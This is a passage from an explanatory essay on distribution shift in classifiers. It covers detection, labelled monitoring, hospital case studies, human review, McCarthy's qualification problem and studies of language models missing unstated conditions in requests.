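The right safeguard depends mostly on whether the new inputs differ from the training data or resemble it but mean something different. The overhead view of a missile differed from the images used to train the Air Force's program, but the picture still showed a missile. A pneumonia patient with asthma resembled many others in the training data, but whether that patient would survive at home depended on treatment that the records left out.

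A rough test for missing context is whether an expert could label the input without knowing where or when it was collected. A missile analyst could label the overhead picture, but an economist would need to know where a person lives before judging their income from the nine columns.

X-rays from a new hospital fall in between, because a radiologist can still read the lungs but the network also relied on signs of which hospital took the image.

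### How out-of-distribution detection scores an input

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how familiar it looks and flags those that score below a threshold. Li and colleagues examine two common kinds. The simpler one uses the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any category. The other uses internal features, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. It measures how far these features lie from the centre of the nearest category, allowing for how widely the training images spread in each direction.

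The invented missile launcher example shows how confidence detectors and distance detectors can both fail. Seen from overhead, a truck has the same length-to-width ratio as a typical launcher in the training data, and a launcher has a higher ratio. The program mislabels the truck and labels the launcher correctly. It is at least 90% sure each time, so a confidence detector passes both. A distance detector flags the launcher and passes the truck.

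Real networks use many features, which give a detector more information, but the measured error rates are still high. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that let 95% of familiar pictures through. With confidence-based scores, an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures also got through. If 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures were unfamiliar, such a detector would flag 495 familiar pictures and at most 40 unfamiliar ones. Over 90% of its alarms would be false, and at least 60 unfamiliar pictures would pass.

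Larger models are better at separating familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, but the improvement with size is slow. Even in the largest model in the study, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, some familiar and unfamiliar pictures had features too similar to separate. A test detector trained on labelled examples of both kinds still had an AUC below 0.95.

Developers can also add a category for "anything else", which works if its training examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters and mice. Developers can instead train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images. This improved detection of unfamiliar objects on most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more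 than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, which the classifier should still have recognised.

Some detectors learn from unlabelled data alone. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves that such a detector must fail when what it learns carries no information about the labels. For example, a detector that had learned only to describe terrain would miss a new type of vehicle on familiar ground.

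A detector that flags inputs unlike the training data is most likely to work on the jungle, snow and overhead images. At a new hospital, it might flag almost every X-ray because so much of each image reveals where it came from, and staff would still not know which of the classifier's answers were wrong. It would have no reason to flag the asthma patient, or a Puerto Rican whose record could just as easily belong to a Californian.

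A simpler safeguard is to check the conditions of use instead of the image. Engineers define an operational design domain, the range of conditions a system is meant to work in, and Hodge and colleagues note that we can't assume safety guarantees hold outside it. If the Air Force's sensors logged their viewing angle, a rule rejecting angles absent from the training data would have stopped the overhead test at once. Such a rule covers only the conditions someone specified, and a system can still fail inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues point out that a rare traffic sign may belong to the domain but appear in too few training images for the model to learn it.

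### How many labelled cases reveal a fall in accuracy

The most general safeguard is to draw a random sample of recent cases, find out the correct answers and count the mistakes. This works for input shift and relation shift alike. To notice a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁, the sample needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

cases. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy has not changed, and an 80% chance of an alarm if it has fallen to p₁. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n is about 109, and the alarm should go off when fewer than about 74% of the sampled answers are right.

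| Accuracy falls from 80% to | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 110 |
| 75% | about 420 |
| 78% | about 2,500 |

By the same formula, about 100 labelled Puerto Rican records would probably have been enough to expose the income classifier's loss.

The formula assumes that the developer knows the old accuracy exactly. If that accuracy also has to be estimated, the required sample grows to about 230 cases in each setting. Checking every month raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to 46%. Cutting the monthly chance of a false alarm to 0.5% raises the required sample to about 200 cases a month.

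Checking an alert for a rare condition requires reviewing even more records. A hospital needs about 110 patients who had sepsis to tell whether the share of cases its alert catches has fallen from 80% to 70%. If sepsis occurs in 6.6% of stays, as it did in the Michigan test, the hospital would have to review about 1,660 stays to find that many patients.

Labels can also come too late, as with loans that take years to mature, or only after people have died. In the invented example of pneumonia patients with asthma, 6% die under the usual care and 30% die at home. If a hospital followed the first 13 patients it sent home and raised the alarm at three deaths, it would have about an 80% chance of noticing the higher death rate. Monitoring would limit the harm but couldn't prevent it, because the alarm depends on patients dying.

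Few hospitals seem to do this work systematically. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers, and found no example of a structured, well-resourced maintenance plan. One interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data looked odd. Another worried that large academic centres monitor a model while nobody checks it at a small community clinic. Recruitment relied partly on personal contacts, so the interviews can't show how common neglect is, but the interviewees knew the risks well and still described makeshift monitoring.

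### Monitoring without labels in Toronto

Labels arrive slowly, so Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues in Toronto tried to monitor a hospital model without them (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, 2025). They studied the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Their model used 91 inputs, mostly laboratory tests and administrative details, to predict which patients would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the distributions of a classifier's outputs for two groups of patients. It used a moving 14-day window to track changes over time.

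The monitor detected differences between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and between patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals and those who didn't. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ran two blood tests, and a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Some of these shifts worsened the model's performance. After the changes in blood testing, its AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases.

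The input monitor could detect these shifts because the inputs changed too, which is consistent with the proof that no input monitor can detect a pure relation shift. A hospital that orders fewer tests produces different records, and the monitor detects that difference whether or not the remaining test results have a new meaning. The researchers had to compare predictions with deaths to learn that the shifts were harmful.

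In February 2015, two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which measures damage to the heart. The monitor detected no shift. The upgrade may have made no difference to the model, or it may have changed what a result meant without visibly changing the distribution of scores. Researchers could find out which by comparing outcomes from before and after the switch, but not by collecting more unlabelled records.

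Retraining needed labels as well. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, the researchers updated the model when the monitor raised an alarm, using recent patients whose outcomes were available. The updated model did better during the pandemic than an unchanged one, but the reported gain of 0.44 in AUC is implausible. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, whereas the original model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main disease groups. Updating also has drawbacks. Training too long on recent cases made the model lose what it had learned earlier, and adding more data from community hospitals made it worse at academic ones.

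Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found a similar link between shifts and performance in intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019. They grouped the years by how similar their data were, and these groups matched those based on how well models trained in one year worked in another. The main break came when the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes. They call their method unsupervised, but it uses records of who died to measure relation shift, so it also needs labels.

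An alarm also leaves open why the data changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing a map of causes and effects that covers both the software and the world it draws data from. When an alarm goes off, engineers would work backwards through it:

1. Find the part of the system where the change first appears, such as the data pipeline or the model.
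2. Look inside that part for a fault, such as a failed job or a new software version.
3. If there is none, check whether a known change outside could explain it.

The proposal's example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. If customers' overall activity drops but each age group is as active as before, the mix of ages has changed. If activity drops within the age groups, something else has changed. For a sudden rise in sepsis alerts, the same procedure could distinguish a broken laboratory feed from sicker patients. No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and the procedure can return "cannot determine" when the cause may be a hidden factor missing from the map. Tracing would therefore help most when software breaks and least when the cause is a variable that nobody thought to include.

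### Local trials and extra variables

In a silent local trial, staff run the classifier on real cases in the new setting and compare its answers with what happens, without acting on them. Such a trial would have exposed the failures of the income classifier in Puerto Rico, Maven in the Philippines and the original sepsis model at Michigan, but it would have required a delay and a few hundred labels at each site. A trial in 2019 would not have revealed failures caused by COVID-19, and a trial without a closed freeway lane could not have tested how Waymo's cars handle one.

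A silent trial would have supported the asthma rule, because the error appears only when the model's answers change treatment, and they don't affect treatment during a silent trial.

The labels from a trial can also help repair a classifier. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 7,650 moves of classifiers between US states. They wrote out each survey record as sentences, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on these. For predicting public health insurance, refitting on just 32 labelled records from the new state raised the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 5.4 points in the 500 moves with the largest relation shifts. The gain was 1.2 points over all 2,550 moves for that task, and only marginal for predicting income. The researchers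 used another 32 local records to choose each model's settings, so they needed 64 in total.

When someone can identify the missing variable, the most direct fix is to record it. This worked in Puerto Rico, and Waymo now does a version of it for its cars by marking regions as blacked out. But this requires collecting training data that cover different values of the variable and keeping the entries up to date.

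Adding an input variable can also help some people more than others. When Subasri and colleagues added diagnosis codes to their model, its average performance improved but the gaps in performance between groups of diseases widened, which the average alone would not have shown.

### Abstention and human review

A classifier can abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to a person or a safe default. If abstention were based on confidence, the Air Force's program would hardly ever have abstained, because its confidence was about 90% even though it was wrong three times in four. In the invented patrol example, a rule to abstain below 80% would have stopped the alarm about the man with the rifle, but only by luck, because the classifier scored him 0.76. If the training data had contained no districts where civilians carry rifles, the score would have been 0.80 and the alarm would have gone ahead.

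Other warning signs can work better, such as a label that keeps changing. In Tempe, Uber's software had changed its label for Elaine Herzberg at least three times by 2.7 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was still more than 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop. A rule to brake whenever a nearby object's label keeps changing could therefore have prevented the collision. Uber had delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms, and this rule would have produced more of them.

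When a classifier abstains, people have to do extra work, and the delay can have consequences. In the stream of 10,000 pictures, people would have to examine about 535 to catch 40 unfamiliar ones. During the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars handed over their decisions at once, and there were too few people to take them. Waiting is a safe default for a loan application, but it is much less safe for a car on a freeway.

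Human review of every answer is a stronger safeguard, but it takes time. During the first wave of COVID-19, the 24 hospitals in the alert study had 1,363 sepsis alerts a day, up from 953. If a nurse needed five minutes to review each alert, the daily work would have risen from 79 to 114 hours.

Review helps only if the reviewer has information that the classifier lacks. A radiologist who reads the lungs independently of the network can catch a score inflated by hospital markings. The reviewers in Minab had no independent information because they all relied on the same outdated entry.

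Reviewing a model's rules can reveal errors that reviewing its individual predictions would miss. A doctor might accept a "low risk" prediction for one young patient with asthma, but the general rule that asthma lowers risk looked wrong to doctors immediately. A few experts can do this kind of review without checking every patient, but only if people can read the model and the error is strange enough to notice.

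### Why designers cannot list every condition

All these safeguards would be easier to implement if designers could list every relevant fact before deploying a classifier. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) explains why they can't and calls this difficulty the qualification problem. His example is the rule that one can cross a river in a rowboat. The boat must have oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, and anyone can still think of another.

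McCarthy illustrates this with an old puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. In the section *Missionaries and Cannibals*, he imagines a listener who proposes walking to a bridge, because the puzzle doesn't rule one out. Once the puzzle excludes bridges, the listener proposes a helicopter, and later objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The listener could keep raising such possibilities however much detail was added to the puzzle.

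His solution was a rule of conjecture that lets a program assume nothing prevents the plan unless the known facts imply that something does. The program can then use the boat without first proving that there is no sea monster. The assumption is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, so if it learns of a new obstacle, such as a leak, it must withdraw the conclusion that the boat can be used.

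McCarthy was writing about programs that reason with explicit statements. A learned classifier also works without a list of conditions, but it does so by averaging over the unlisted conditions in its training data. When the mix of those conditions changes, there is no statement to withdraw, because the old mix is built into the classifier's weights.

Nobody can list every condition a classifier depends on (the qualification problem), but a partial list, with items such as camera angles and closed lanes, is still useful. Labeling a sample of cases can reveal a loss of accuracy even when nobody anticipated the cause.

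### Telling a general model the context in words

One reply is that large language models make the list unnecessary because they have learned a great deal of background knowledge, and an operator can supply the rest in a sentence, such as "civilians in this district commonly carry rifles". That takes far less work than collecting data on a new variable and refitting a classifier.

Zeng and colleagues tried a modest version of this by adding a Wikipedia text about each state's economy, or background written by GPT-4. Without refitting on local records, the added text improved predictions of income but worsened predictions of who had moved house. After refitting, the Wikipedia text improved predictions of public insurance by 1.4 points on average. An article on the economy may not mention who qualifies for insurance, so a better-chosen text might have helped more. The experiment dates from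 2024 and used the language model only to encode text, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do when they reason about the context.

In February 2026, a question spread online about whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests with an unstated obstacle, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models accounted for the obstacle in 54.8% of them. The researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so the figure doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

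The models often had the knowledge they needed. Some pointed out the obstacle and then carried out the task anyway, and many could explain it when asked outside the original task. Wu and colleagues found that better instructions alone removed much of the problem. But every request contained an obstacle, so an instruction that only made a model object more often would also have raised its score.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a few words. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, removes the problem of weight. A model that accounts for the condition should change its answer. All ten models acted on an absent condition more often than they missed one that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but it behaved as if the condition applied in 18% of the trials where it didn't. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched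 the human raters. One of the 12 planned tests of better instructions showed an improvement. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

An instruction can also lose its effect when the prompt contains many others. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), prompting one model to reason in set steps raised its success rate on the car wash question from 0% to 85%. In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method scored 100% in a 10-line prompt but between 0% and 30% in a 60-line prompt like those companies use in products.

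These tests mostly require a model to supply facts itself, which is harder than using stated facts, so they are weak evidence against telling a model the context. A stronger objection is that a sentence describing the context rarely includes how much it matters. Learning that civilians carry rifles should lower the threat score, but whether it should fall to 0.40 or 0.05 depends on what share of armed men in that district are dangerous, and estimating that share requires labeled examples.

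Somebody also has to realise the fact is worth stating and get it to the right place. In Minab, the analyst's note about the site never reached the target list.
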